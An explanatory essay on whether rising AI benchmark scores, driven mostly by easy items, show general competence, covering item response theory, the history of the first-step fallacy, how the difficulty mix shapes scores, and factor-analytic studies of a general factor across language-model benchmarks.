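# Does progress on the easy parts of a benchmark show general competence?

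## What is being inferred when a benchmark score rises?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of items that a system gets right. MMLU-Pro, for instance, is a large collection of exam-style questions meant to test general understanding and reasoning. A developer runs a new model on it, counts the correct answers and reports the percentage alongside those of earlier models.

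Benchmark scores often rise for years, but unevenly. Systems master the easier items first, while still scoring at or near zero on the unsolved part of the benchmark. People still read the total score as a measure of how capable a system is, and some also take it as a sign that the system has reached general competence or come close to it. General competence means the ability to do the whole range of tasks in a domain, or across domains, including tasks that aren't in the test. Researchers were arguing about whether gains on easy items can justify that conclusion decades before the current benchmarks existed.

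### From score to ability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark result is never a direct measurement of capability. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what it means to be capable at the task, and most evaluators leave that theory unstated. The usual one comes from classical test theory, an early twentieth-century approach to scoring exams in which the observed score equals a true score plus random error. In practice, evaluators average over the items, giving each the same weight, so a system that solves any 70 of 100 items scores 70%.

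Item response theory is the main alternative. It is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. The simplest member has one parameter per item:

$$\Pr(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}))}$$

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a system's chance of solving an item depends only on the gap between them. An item's difficulty is defined as the level of ability at which a system solves it half the time. A system one unit above that level solves the item about 73% of the time, a system three units above about 95%, and a system three units below about 5%. Fuller versions of the model add a number for how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, or replace the single ability with several.

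The choice of theory can change the estimate of a model's ability. Jo and Wilson ran seven open-source language models through two sets of short tasks and scored the results under both theories. The rankings of the models mostly agreed. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's items were easier and correct answers counted for less.

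### Three claims that a rising score may have to support

1. The system is better than its predecessor.
2. The system is part of the way to competence.
3. The system will soon be fully competent.

People slide between these easily, and they ask for very different amounts of evidence.

Claiming that a model has improved requires only a fair comparison. Making the comparison fair takes some care, because rewording a question or changing a language model's settings can shift its score systematically, and repeated runs do not average out this shift. Many developers only want a benchmark to show improvement. Jo and Wilson describe the view that benchmarks are engineering tools for quick iteration, and that a plain average is good enough as long as it correlates with better performance in use.

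The claim that a system is part of the way to competence depends on what competence is and how a system reaches it. A traveller who has memorised twice as many phrases as last month is better with the phrasebook, but whether she is closer to speaking the language depends on whether fluency can be built up phrase by phrase. The claim that a system will be competent soon requires all of this, and also that the rate of progress will hold until then.

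### Three bridging assumptions

The inference at issue runs roughly as follows. Systems have gained steadily on a benchmark that represents some domain, mostly by mastering its easier items, so they are generally competent in that domain or close to it. As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. Three assumptions would help to close the gap:

- Common ability: the easy parts and the hard parts draw on the same underlying ability.
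- One scale: easy and hard items lie on a single continuous scale, so that more of what solved the easy ones will in time solve the hard ones.
- Dispensability: the whole can do without what is still missing.

Common ability and one scale together support the forecast that the unsolved part will be solved if progress continues. Dispensability supports the claim that the system is already good enough because the unsolved part doesn't matter much. Someone can accept either conclusion and reject the other.

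The one-parameter formula has the forecast built in, because it contains a single ability term and a single axis of difficulty. If a system solves easy items 95% of the time and items six units harder 5% of the time, and its ability then rises by three units, the formula predicts 99.8% on the easy items and 50% on the hard ones. That jump on the hard items follows from the model's form, and it becomes a finding only if someone checks that real systems behave this way.

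The assumption of a common ability would fail if the hard items needed a sub-skill, meaning an ability that some items need and others do not. In a cognitive diagnostic model, each test-taker has or lacks each of a list of sub-skills, and each item requires some subset of them. Jo and Wilson's example is the sum 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. In the strictest version, test-takers get an item right if they have every sub-skill it requires and wrong otherwise, apart from careless slips and lucky guesses. A pupil who can only add may go from answering half of the pure addition items correctly to nearly all of them, which raises her score. She will still fail the mixed items, and the teacher cannot tell from her progress in addition when that will change. Whether AI systems fit this model or the one-parameter formula better is an empirical question. One source of evidence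 is the correlations between tests, from which statisticians extract a so-called general factor.

The one-scale assumption can fail even where a common ability exists. The order of difficulty may differ between people and machines, so the items that a benchmark's designers expect to be solved last may not be the hardest for machines. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) discusses the best-known form of this mismatch, Moravec's paradox. Checkers and intelligence tests have been comparatively easy for machines, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old have been very hard. The scale may also have a gap, where the method that solved the easy items can't solve the hard ones even with further development.

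How much a system's errors matter depends on what people use its output for. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, considered a program whose output is smooth, complete and "95%" correct, a figure he did not mean literally. He granted that less than high quality is satisfactory in very many situations, but he thought such output dangerous where accuracy is essential. The wrong 5% reads as fluently as the rest, so a human editor has few cues about where to look, and a user might act on a mistranslation. He preferred a machine that printed several possible translations and let the editor choose, though its output would look much less impressive.

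### The fallacy of the first step

When the first conference on machine translation met at MIT in 1952, Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on the subject. By the end of 1958, the field occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about three million dollars a year. Many of these workers had come to feel that a working system was close. In his report, Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, which arose because many problems had been solved fairly easily and an expert reader could often make good sense of the output. In the terms used above, people had counted items and overlooked difficulty. The solved problems were "indeed many but just the simplest ones", and the "few" that remained were very hard.

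According to Nirenburg's (1995) summary, Bar-Hillel also held that fully automatic, high-quality translation requires a machine that can process meaning. If he was right, the remaining problems required a sub-skill that the programs of the day lacked altogether, and the common-ability assumption failed.

The general version of this point became known as the fallacy of the first step. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), getting a machine to do something badly that it could not do at all before is usually a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing it correctly. Bar-Hillel illustrated this with chess in a talk in October 1967. If a computer plays the first six or seven moves well, nobody can deduce that it will play the rest of the game well.

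The day before Bar-Hillel's talk, Seymour Papert of MIT had claimed at the same meeting that a chess program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded in his talk that he seemed to have been wrong. He later went to MIT and played the program himself. It answered each move by the book within a second until the tenth, when he grew bored and chose a move that no expert would recommend. The program then took about a minute and a half to reply and blundered so badly that he had practically won.

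Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, had meanwhile applied the objection to all of artificial intelligence. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) quoted Bar-Hillel's passage about the simplest problems and found the same pattern in game playing and problem solving, with early success on simple tasks, or poor work on complex ones, followed by diminishing returns. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an early anthology of AI research, had defined progress as displacement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first person to reach the top of a tree had made tangible progress toward the moon.

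The question he asked next is more useful than the tree image people remember. Is the field moving along a continuum like that of velocity, where each gain is harder as the speed of light comes nearer, or does it face a discontinuity, like the man in the tree? In the first case, every gain is real progress toward the goal, and only the claim that the field will get there soon is in doubt. In the second, the claim to be part of the way there is also false. The claim of improvement is true in both cases, since the man in the tree is higher than he was on the ground.

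Dreyfus thought the evidence pointed to a discontinuity, which he explained by distinguishing two steps in how people play chess. A player first notices that some area of the board deserves attention, then works through the possible moves there one by one. Programs could do the second step, which Dreyfus called counting out. They succeeded at games, or parts of games, where counting out was feasible, and failed where the possibilities grew too fast for it. On his account, the easy and hard parts of chess needed different abilities, so a program that could only count out would still be expected to succeed on the easy parts.

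Much of Papert's (1968) reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, is polemic, but some of it bears on how to read a score. Papert objected that Dreyfus kept asking whether computers can play chess, yes or no, when some computers could play to some degree and only a graded measure could show how well. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert added that claiming a limit exists has no bearing on research unless the claim includes where the limit is. Dreyfus had said that the boundary was near, but Greenblatt's chess program beat him while one of his papers was in press. If that was a significant development, Papert argued, Dreyfus's evidence for the boundary's location was unreliable. If it wasn't, then "near"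 was compatible with a boundary beyond most human performance.

The same program beat one critic and collapsed against another. Single games prove little, and both accounts come from participants in the dispute. Bar-Hillel's game still looks like a small, clear example of the problem, because the program's good early moves seem to have come from stored openings, which don't help once an opponent plays a move outside them.

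Mitchell restated the objection in 2021 as the first of four fallacies in thinking about AI, the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She notes that people had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps toward something general. She credits the term to Bar-Hillel and gives the moon comparison in a version by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, with a monkey in place of the man. Her remarks about what machines could not yet do describe the systems of 2021 and are now dated, but her separate point about the names of benchmarks holds up better. The best systems had already outscored human test-takers on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines announced that machines outperform people at understanding language. She argues that the benchmark covered only a limited version of that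 ability, and that many similar benchmarks let systems exploit statistical shortcuts in the questions. This is a worry about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. It applies to the easy items too, since a gain on them may not show even a small improvement in that ability.

Macklovitch's *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (1995) appeared some 36 years after Bar-Hillel's report on translation. By 2021, however, Mitchell was listing chess, Go and the translation of sentences between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out relatively easy for machines. The early work on chess seems to have led toward the eventual success, but translation succeeded mostly through different methods. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, still relied mainly on counting out moves, with vastly more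 hardware, much as Papert's remark about capacity would suggest. Modern translation systems are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text. They did not grow out of the dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules of the 1950s, and Bar-Hillel's report has a section against overestimating statistics.

This record supports a weak version of the objection better than a strong one, and Dreyfus's late writing contains both. The weak version, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus 2012), is that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting ultimate success. That seems right, because the prediction depends on the bridging assumptions, which early success doesn't supply. The strong version is that there is no reason to think AI research is making any progress toward AI, or that AI is even possible. This doesn't follow from the weak version. An invalid inference can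 still have a true conclusion, and machines were once bad at every skill they now perform reliably. Early success that will lead to ultimate success can look the same at the time as early success that won't. Telling them apart takes evidence about the particular case, such as whether the systems that do better on the easy items also do better on the hard ones, and whether results on items of middling difficulty fall in between.

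## How does the mix of easy and hard items shape the score?

A percentage score is an average over items of whatever difficulty the benchmark's designers included. The same system can score very differently on two benchmarks that cover the same domain with the same kinds of item, just because one contains more easy items.

### The same year on two benchmarks

Suppose a system solves 50% of easy items at the start of a year and 90% at the end, but never solves a hard one. Benchmark A has 80% easy items and 20% hard ones, and Benchmark B has the reverse. The system's score rises from 40% to 72% on A and from 10% to 18% on B. Someone who sees only the chart for A will probably conclude that the system is close to mastering the domain, while someone who sees only the chart for B will probably conclude that it has hardly started.

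Extrapolating the scores in a straight line is even more misleading. As long as the system solves no hard items, its score can't go above 80 on A or 20 on B, and at the current rates it would reach both limits in three months. A straight line instead has A gaining its missing 28 points in ten and a half months, at 32 points a year, and B reaching 100 after more than ten years. Neither trend contains any information about the hard items, because every point gained so far came from easy ones.

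The mix also affects which advances look large. Suppose that in the following year, success on easy items stays at 90% and success on hard items rises from 0% to 50%. This is arguably a more important advance than the previous year's. On A, the score rises by only 10 points, to 82, and a commentator could write in good faith that progress has slowed to a third of its earlier pace. On B, it rises by 40 points, to 58, which is five times the previous year's gain.

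### The score as a weighted average over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give this a general form. They place every item on a difficulty axis that runs from 0 to 1, and write $s(z)$ for a system's expected success rate on items of difficulty $z$. If a benchmark has $n$ items with difficulties $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i) = \int s(z)\,d\nu(z)$$

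Here $\nu$ is the benchmark's distribution of difficulty, which puts a weight of $1/n$ at each item's difficulty. For Benchmark A, it puts a weight of 0.8 at one difficulty and 0.2 at another. The curve $s$ depends on the system and $\nu$ depends on the designers, and $S$ alone is not enough to recover either.

A benchmark score can mislead when the benchmark's mix of difficulties differs from the evaluator's target distribution, such as the mix of problems that users will bring. Sun and colleagues call this measure mismatch. Its size is the average distance that items would have to move along the difficulty axis to turn the benchmark's distribution into the target (the 1-Wasserstein distance). Theorem 2.1 shows that if the performance gap between two systems changes by at most $L$ per unit of difficulty, the gap in their benchmark scores differs from the gap under the target distribution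 by at most $L$ times the mismatch. If the gap under the target is larger than that, the benchmark can't rank the two systems in the wrong order.

In the example, an evaluator might run Benchmark A when the users' problems follow the mix of Benchmark B. If the easy items are at 0.2 and the hard ones at 0.8, turning A into B means moving 60% of the items by 0.6, so the mismatch is 0.36. The year's improvement is 40 points at 0.2 and nothing at 0.8. If it shrinks evenly in between, $L$ is about 67 points per unit. Multiplying the mismatch by $L$ gives a bound of 24 points, which is exactly the difference between the 32-point gain on A and the 8-point gain that matters to the users. The bound will usually be looser. Evaluators also rarely know $L$, so the theorem is more useful as a reason to care about the mix than as a way to put error bars on a score.

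The other failure is a coverage gap, a stretch of the difficulty axis with no items in it. Suppose a system's success rate rises by a fixed amount over one stretch of the axis, and an evaluator tests for the improvement with a false-alarm rate of 5%. By Theorem 2.3, if that stretch is no longer than the benchmark's largest gap, then in the worst case the test detects the improvement only 5% of the time, however often the evaluator repeats the runs, because the stretch can fit between two neighbouring items. A stretch longer than the largest gap must contain at least one item, so enough repetition will reveal the improvement almost surely.

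If benchmarks A and B contain only items at difficulty 0.2 and 0.8, a system could learn to solve everything from 0.3 to 0.7 without gaining a point on either. The lack of medium-difficulty items would seriously hamper anyone trying to use results on such items to forecast performance on the unsolved part.

It is less clear how often real improvements are hidden this way. Under the one-parameter formula from item response theory, a rise in ability raises the chance of success on every item, so a gain confined to one band of difficulty is impossible. Sun and colleagues use that same formula to place items on the axis, so their method of estimating difficulty would be wrong in the worst case of their theorem. They also tested a version with a sharpness parameter, but the one-parameter formula scored better on a standard statistical criterion for 21 of 25 benchmarks. Models with two or three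 separate abilities mostly failed to produce stable estimates, so it remains unclear whether a single ability is enough.

### Twenty-five real benchmarks

To see how common the two failures are, Sun and colleagues examined 25 popular benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction following and agentic tasks, which require a system to act over many steps. They ran 12 language models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, on every item in most of the benchmarks and estimated each item's difficulty from which models got it right. For the four agentic benchmarks, they used published results.

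They had no target distribution for any of these benchmarks, so they compared each one with an even spread of difficulty. They argue that this is the only choice that favours no part of the difficulty range. If two systems differ by some average amount over the whole range, and nobody knows where the difference lies, an even spread always shows that average, while any other spread could show less.

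Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, meaning their items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full range to be evenly spread. The largest mismatch was 0.178, on the science questions of ScienceQA, and the mathematics set MATH-500 had 0.164. Eight benchmarks had a gap, a stretch with no items, covering at least a tenth of the axis. Several of these are small, such as the AIME competition sets with 30 problems each, and small sets naturally have wide gaps. But HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, had a gap of 0.165 and was the only benchmark to meet both thresholds.

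An uneven mix of easy and hard items isn't a defect if it matches what the evaluator wants to know. The mismatch value doesn't show direction, so a benchmark with too many easy items can get the same value as one with too many hard ones. The difficulty scale is also relative to each benchmark, because Sun and colleagues rescaled the difficulties so that the easiest item sits at 0 and the hardest at 1.

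The method also can't rank the difficulty of items that no model has solved, because their records are identical. It gives a problem that models are close to solving the same difficulty as one that they won't solve for decades.

### What "halfway" would require

People often treat a score as an amount of progress. Whether that makes sense depends on the kind of scale, which the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified in 1946. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order of the numbers has meaning. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. Going from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius is the same warming as going from 2 to 3, but 2 degrees isn't twice as hot as 1, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, which is needed for "twice as much" to make sense.

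Calling something halfway requires equal intervals and two agreed endpoints. Water at 50 degrees Celsius, for example, is halfway between freezing and boiling. A benchmark score is on a ratio scale as long as it only counts solved items, since 40 solved items are twice as many as 20. But solving twice as many items does not necessarily mean having twice as much ability.

Two essays from 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, argue that this step almost always fails. In the earlier one, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026), Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, calls the typical benchmark a grab-bag of tasks. The designers' choice of tasks stretches some regions of the scale and compresses others, so ten points gained early may reflect a very different amount of progress from ten points gained later.

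Lizka's example is FrontierMath, which at the time of the essay had 300 main problems, most of them very hard for people. A score of 50% would not mean "we're halfway to automating math", and a system at 30% is not three-fifths of the way to a system at 50%. If a new system suddenly solves 60 more problems, its mathematical ability may have jumped, or the 60 problems may be similar and all require one skill that earlier systems lacked. Finding out requires looking at which problems the system solved, and the percentage then adds little. Lizka admits to having no real background in benchmarking or statistics, but the argument doesn't depend on expertise and is easy to check with the one-parameter formula.

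Take Benchmarks A and B again, this time with easy items at difficulty 0 and hard items at difficulty 6 on the formula's own scale, and let a system's ability rise in equal steps of two units:

| Ability | Score on A (80% easy) | Score on B (20% easy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 71 | 19 |
| 4 | 81 | 29 |
| 6 | 90 | 60 |

The gains on A are 31, 10 and 9 points, so progress seems to be stalling. On B, they are 9, 10 and 31 points, so progress seems to be speeding up. But the ability behind both columns rises at a constant pace. In this imaginary case, unlike the earlier one, a single ability governs all the items and the hard ones do start to be solved. Even so, the first two rows hardly differ from the year in the earlier case, where the hard items would never be solved.

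The later essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), goes further. Lewis would say that even the equal steps in the left-hand column come from the formula. The logistic curve is a convention, and other curves can fit benchmark data about as well, though each would space the same systems differently. Lewis applies this to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses such a curve to combine many benchmarks into one number.

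If someone solved that problem and found a curve that everyone accepted, we would have a proper scale of how well systems answer the questions. Lewis argues that getting from there to what people care about is a separate step. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but nobody would say they are 50% better. Running speed has a proper scale and helps in football, but footballing ability doesn't rise in proportion to it. The relation between the score and what people care about can also differ between domains. An autopilot may be useless until it gets nearly every input right, so only the last fraction of a percent counts. In science, even a low rate of producing breakthroughs could transform a field, so most of the value would come at the bottom of the scale.

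The endpoints of the scale are also a problem. Lewis points out that a score of zero rarely means a system has no ability, and a score of 100% rarely means mastery. So even if the intervals between scores were equal, we wouldn't know what a system at 50% was halfway between.

Averaging over many benchmarks may not help much, because designers want benchmarks that separate the current systems and so tend to pick items near the limit of what those systems can do. Lizka suspects that the resulting biases won't cancel out, and guesses that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide about as much evidence as three independent observations.

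The essays are not fully independent of each other. Lewis was a contractor with Forethought when he wrote his, and he cites Lizka's essay and thanks her for comments on a draft.

### What a score can still support

Both authors accept that scores can usually rank systems. Lewis explains that a ranking on a test carries over to the underlying ability as long as scores and ability rise together, but the sizes of the differences between scores carry over only if the two are related almost by a law of nature.

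If one system does at least as well as another at every difficulty, it won't score lower on any mix of items. If each does better at some difficulties, the mix determines which scores higher. For example, suppose one system solves 90% of easy items and no hard ones, while another solves 80% of easy items and 20% of hard ones. The first system wins by 72 to 68 on Benchmark A, where 80% of the items are easy, but loses by 18 to 32 on Benchmark B, where 20% are easy.

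Such crossings occur. Lizka gives rough figures from December 2025 for two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, both now well behind the frontier. One solved about 40% of FrontierMath's three main tiers and about 20% of the extra-difficult Tier 4, while the other solved about 60% of the main tiers and 5% of Tier 4. The second model would score higher overall unless Tier 4 made up more than about 57% of the problems.

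An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that the mix usually distorts rankings only modestly. They removed items from each of eight mathematics benchmarks until the remaining difficulties were close to evenly spread, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven combined. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random left it at 0.895. Most of the benchmarks already agreed well with the others, and three showed no change. The exception was Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. If these were the same models that Sun and colleagues used to estimate difficulty, they ranged from tiny to very large, which makes them easy to rank. Rankings of similarly capable frontier models are probably more sensitive to the mix.

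Lewis notes that people can often go beyond ranking and tell which of two gaps is bigger, even without a unit for either. Most would agree, for example, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland. So it can be reasonable to call one advance in AI larger than another when the difference is obvious. But such judgments quickly become unreliable when the gaps are similar in size or the systems differ in several ways at once, and extrapolating a trend line requires much more than knowing which gap is larger.

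Another option is to measure something that already has units. Lizka worries less about studies of how much faster people work with AI help, the profits that an AI agent earns, and time horizons, which measure the length of task that a system can complete. Half the time and twice the profit are meaningful quantities. Lewis replies that these measures, including time horizons, still measure something other than capability, and that their relation to capability can be as distorted as before. He thinks economic measures are the least bad option because people care about them directly. I think a natural unit does give "halfway" a meaning once someone has named a target in that unit, such as a tenfold speed-up on a given kind of work, but it doesn't establish whether reaching the target would amount to general competence.

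Designers can also choose items to fill gaps in difficulty. Sun and colleagues built a procedure in which a language model rewrites existing items until their estimated difficulty falls in the middle of a gap, and people then check the results. Adding three such items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of each benchmark's three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Filling gaps makes a benchmark more sensitive, but an even spread of difficulty is still a default choice and doesn't describe anything in the world.

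A percentage score means more when the items are drawn from the actual work in a domain. Lizka mentions GDPval, which aims at a representative sample of knowledge-work tasks and has judges blindly compare the output of AI systems with that of people. With a sample like that, the mix of easy and hard items reflects the work and is no longer arbitrary. If 80% of the tasks in some job really are easy, then a system that scores 72 on Benchmark A can do about 72% of the tasks in that job, though an employer might prefer to weight the tasks by hours or by how serious a failure would be. A system that can't solve hard items can score at most 80, and will leave the remaining fifth of the job's tasks undone.

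## Do scores on different tests rise together?

The common-ability assumption can be partly checked against data. If maths, coding and reading all depend on one ability, systems that score higher on a test of one should usually score higher on tests of the others. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in people for more than a century.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, g or general intelligence, explains it, but the pattern holds whether or not he was right. Researchers have since found it across many test batteries, populations and cultures (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

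### From a table of correlations to one dimension

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. A battery of 12 tests has 66 correlations, one for each pair of tests, so researchers look for a shorter description. The simplest method is principal component analysis, which first rescales each test's scores to have a variance of 1. It then finds the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most across test-takers, with the squared weights required to add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component.

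Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.8. Then

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.8\\0.8&1&0.8\\0.8&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}
=2.6\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Multiplying the table by equal weights returns the same weights, scaled by 2.6. Such weights form an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue, which is also the variance of the corresponding total. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of it. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.2 and account for about 7% each, so one number per test-taker is nearly as informative as all three scores.

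For $K$ tests with a mean correlation of $\bar r$, the first component always carries at least

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,\bar r}{K}$$

of the variance, and exactly that much if all the correlations are equal. Three tests that correlate at 0.5 give 67%, but twelve such tests give only 54%. Three tests with no correlation at all still give 33%. Percentages from batteries of three to five tests therefore look more impressive than they should beside those from larger ones.

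Factor analysis is a similar method. It treats each score as the sum of a part that comes from one or more common factors and a part specific to that test. When there is only one factor, a test's loading is its correlation with that factor, and two tests should correlate at the product of their loadings. In the example, each loading is therefore the square root of 0.8, or 0.89. The factor accounts for 80% of the variance, while the first component of the same table accounts for 87%. Researchers call both the factor and the first component a general factor.

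In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, give 40 to 50% for the general factor and an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 between tests.

To apply the method to AI, researchers substitute models for people and benchmarks for mental tests. The result describes how models differ from one another, not how good they are. A group of models that all score below 20% could have a perfect positive manifold. A benchmark on which every model scores zero has no variation, so it can't correlate with anything and drops out of the analysis. For the same reason, these methods can't detect the part of a benchmark that no model has begun to solve.

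### The early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models, GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. Correlations between tasks were largely positive and averaged 0.56, but the researchers concluded that the models' capabilities are "not monolithic". Three factors together explained 82% of the variance. The researchers named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text), based on the tasks associated with each.

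The three factors did not all rise together when developers changed how they trained a model. Models given instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow users' requests, tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. This is expected, since the tuning moves a model away from pure text prediction.

A sample of 29 is very small for factor analysis, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that their factor model fitted the data poorly. A second, Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave much the same three factors. But two versions of InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for nearly four-fifths of the variation in the published reasoning scores. A separate reasoning factor may be real, but in this sample it mostly reflects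 two closely related models doing well on the same tasks.

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. On 12 tests, all 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, and a weaker second factor covered tests of knowledge and reading.

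This general factor looks stronger than the human one, partly because random error in test scores lowers correlations and the AI tests had far less of it. Their median reliability, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was 0.97. Ilić and Gignac put the figure for the parts of a standard human intelligence test at 0.88 on paper and probably 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. The usual correction for this error would raise an average human correlation of 0.475 to between 0.54 and 0.63, but the AI figure only to 0.75, which would narrow the gap.

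The set of tests was also narrow. None assessed spatial ability, and nine of the twelve were subsets of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were almost a single test. Many of the 591 models were small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters, and many were variants of the same few base models. Repeating the analysis with looser rules for removing duplicates gave very similar results, but that doesn't show what would happen with stricter ones.

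### Newer models and different benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared around 15 benchmarks by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. This suits benchmarks better than ordinary correlation because scores flatten out near the ceiling. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's notes on method swap the last two figures, presumably by mistake. The difference between them is small, so a maths benchmark predicts how models rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts how they rank on another maths benchmark.

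Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Epoch warns that the spread of release dates strongly affects how closely benchmarks agree. If a sample runs from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the models of late 2025, almost any two benchmarks will rank the models in roughly the same order. They can disagree much more if the sample covers only a year of releases.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) has the largest recent sample, with published results for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. The analysis found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. If this factor alone accounted for the correlations between benchmarks, any two benchmarks would correlate at about 0.58 or higher.

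The same authors also adapted tests that neuropsychologists give to patients and ran ten models on them. The models' average across these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one test, the image version of Raven's matrices, hardly correlated with the standard average (0.09). In this puzzle, the test-taker infers the missing figure in a three-by-three grid. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7, so this is weak evidence of an exception to the manifold. Still, researchers have mostly tested the manifold on the sort of benchmark that developers like to report.

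Of these studies, only Krakauer's examines whether the general factor changes over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Eight of the benchmarks had enough overlap for a reliable comparison, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with a mean of 0.82. For the 19 models with complete results on five core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

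Part of that 90% arises because later models are better at nearly everything. Pooling several years of releases therefore produces high correlations even if models released in the same month differ in unrelated ways. Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and keeping only the differences from the line, so that a model counted as strong only if it beat the trend for its date. The first component's share fell to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. This is probably the best evidence here that the manifold reflects more than progress over time, although 19 models is a small sample and a straight line describes the trend only roughly.

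He then split the models by period and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer. Krakauer suggests the general factor rose while all the developers were scaling up similar models, then fell as they specialised.

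The 64% comes from four models, which are too few to test for structure across four benchmarks, as Krakauer acknowledges. He calls the result descriptive. If four models had random scores on four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average. The 64% is therefore consistent with a general factor that has disappeared, or with one that is as strong as ever but happened to look weak in these four models.

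The earlier part of the decline has somewhat better support. On the five core benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second period and the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between models. But average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and models that bunch near a ceiling have less room to differ. This lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

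### How many factors are there?

Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić and Gignac found a strong one and a weaker one, and Haznitrama and colleagues found one. The studies used different models and tests, but they also used different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Any table of correlations between $K$ tests has $K$ components, so researchers have to decide which of them are more than noise.

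The oldest common rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component carries more variance than a single test does. In small samples this keeps too many components, because chance pushes some eigenvalues above 1. Horn's parallel analysis tries to correct for this by shuffling the scores within each benchmark, which destroys any relation between benchmarks, and computing the eigenvalues again. After thousands of shuffles, the analyst keeps a component only if its real eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

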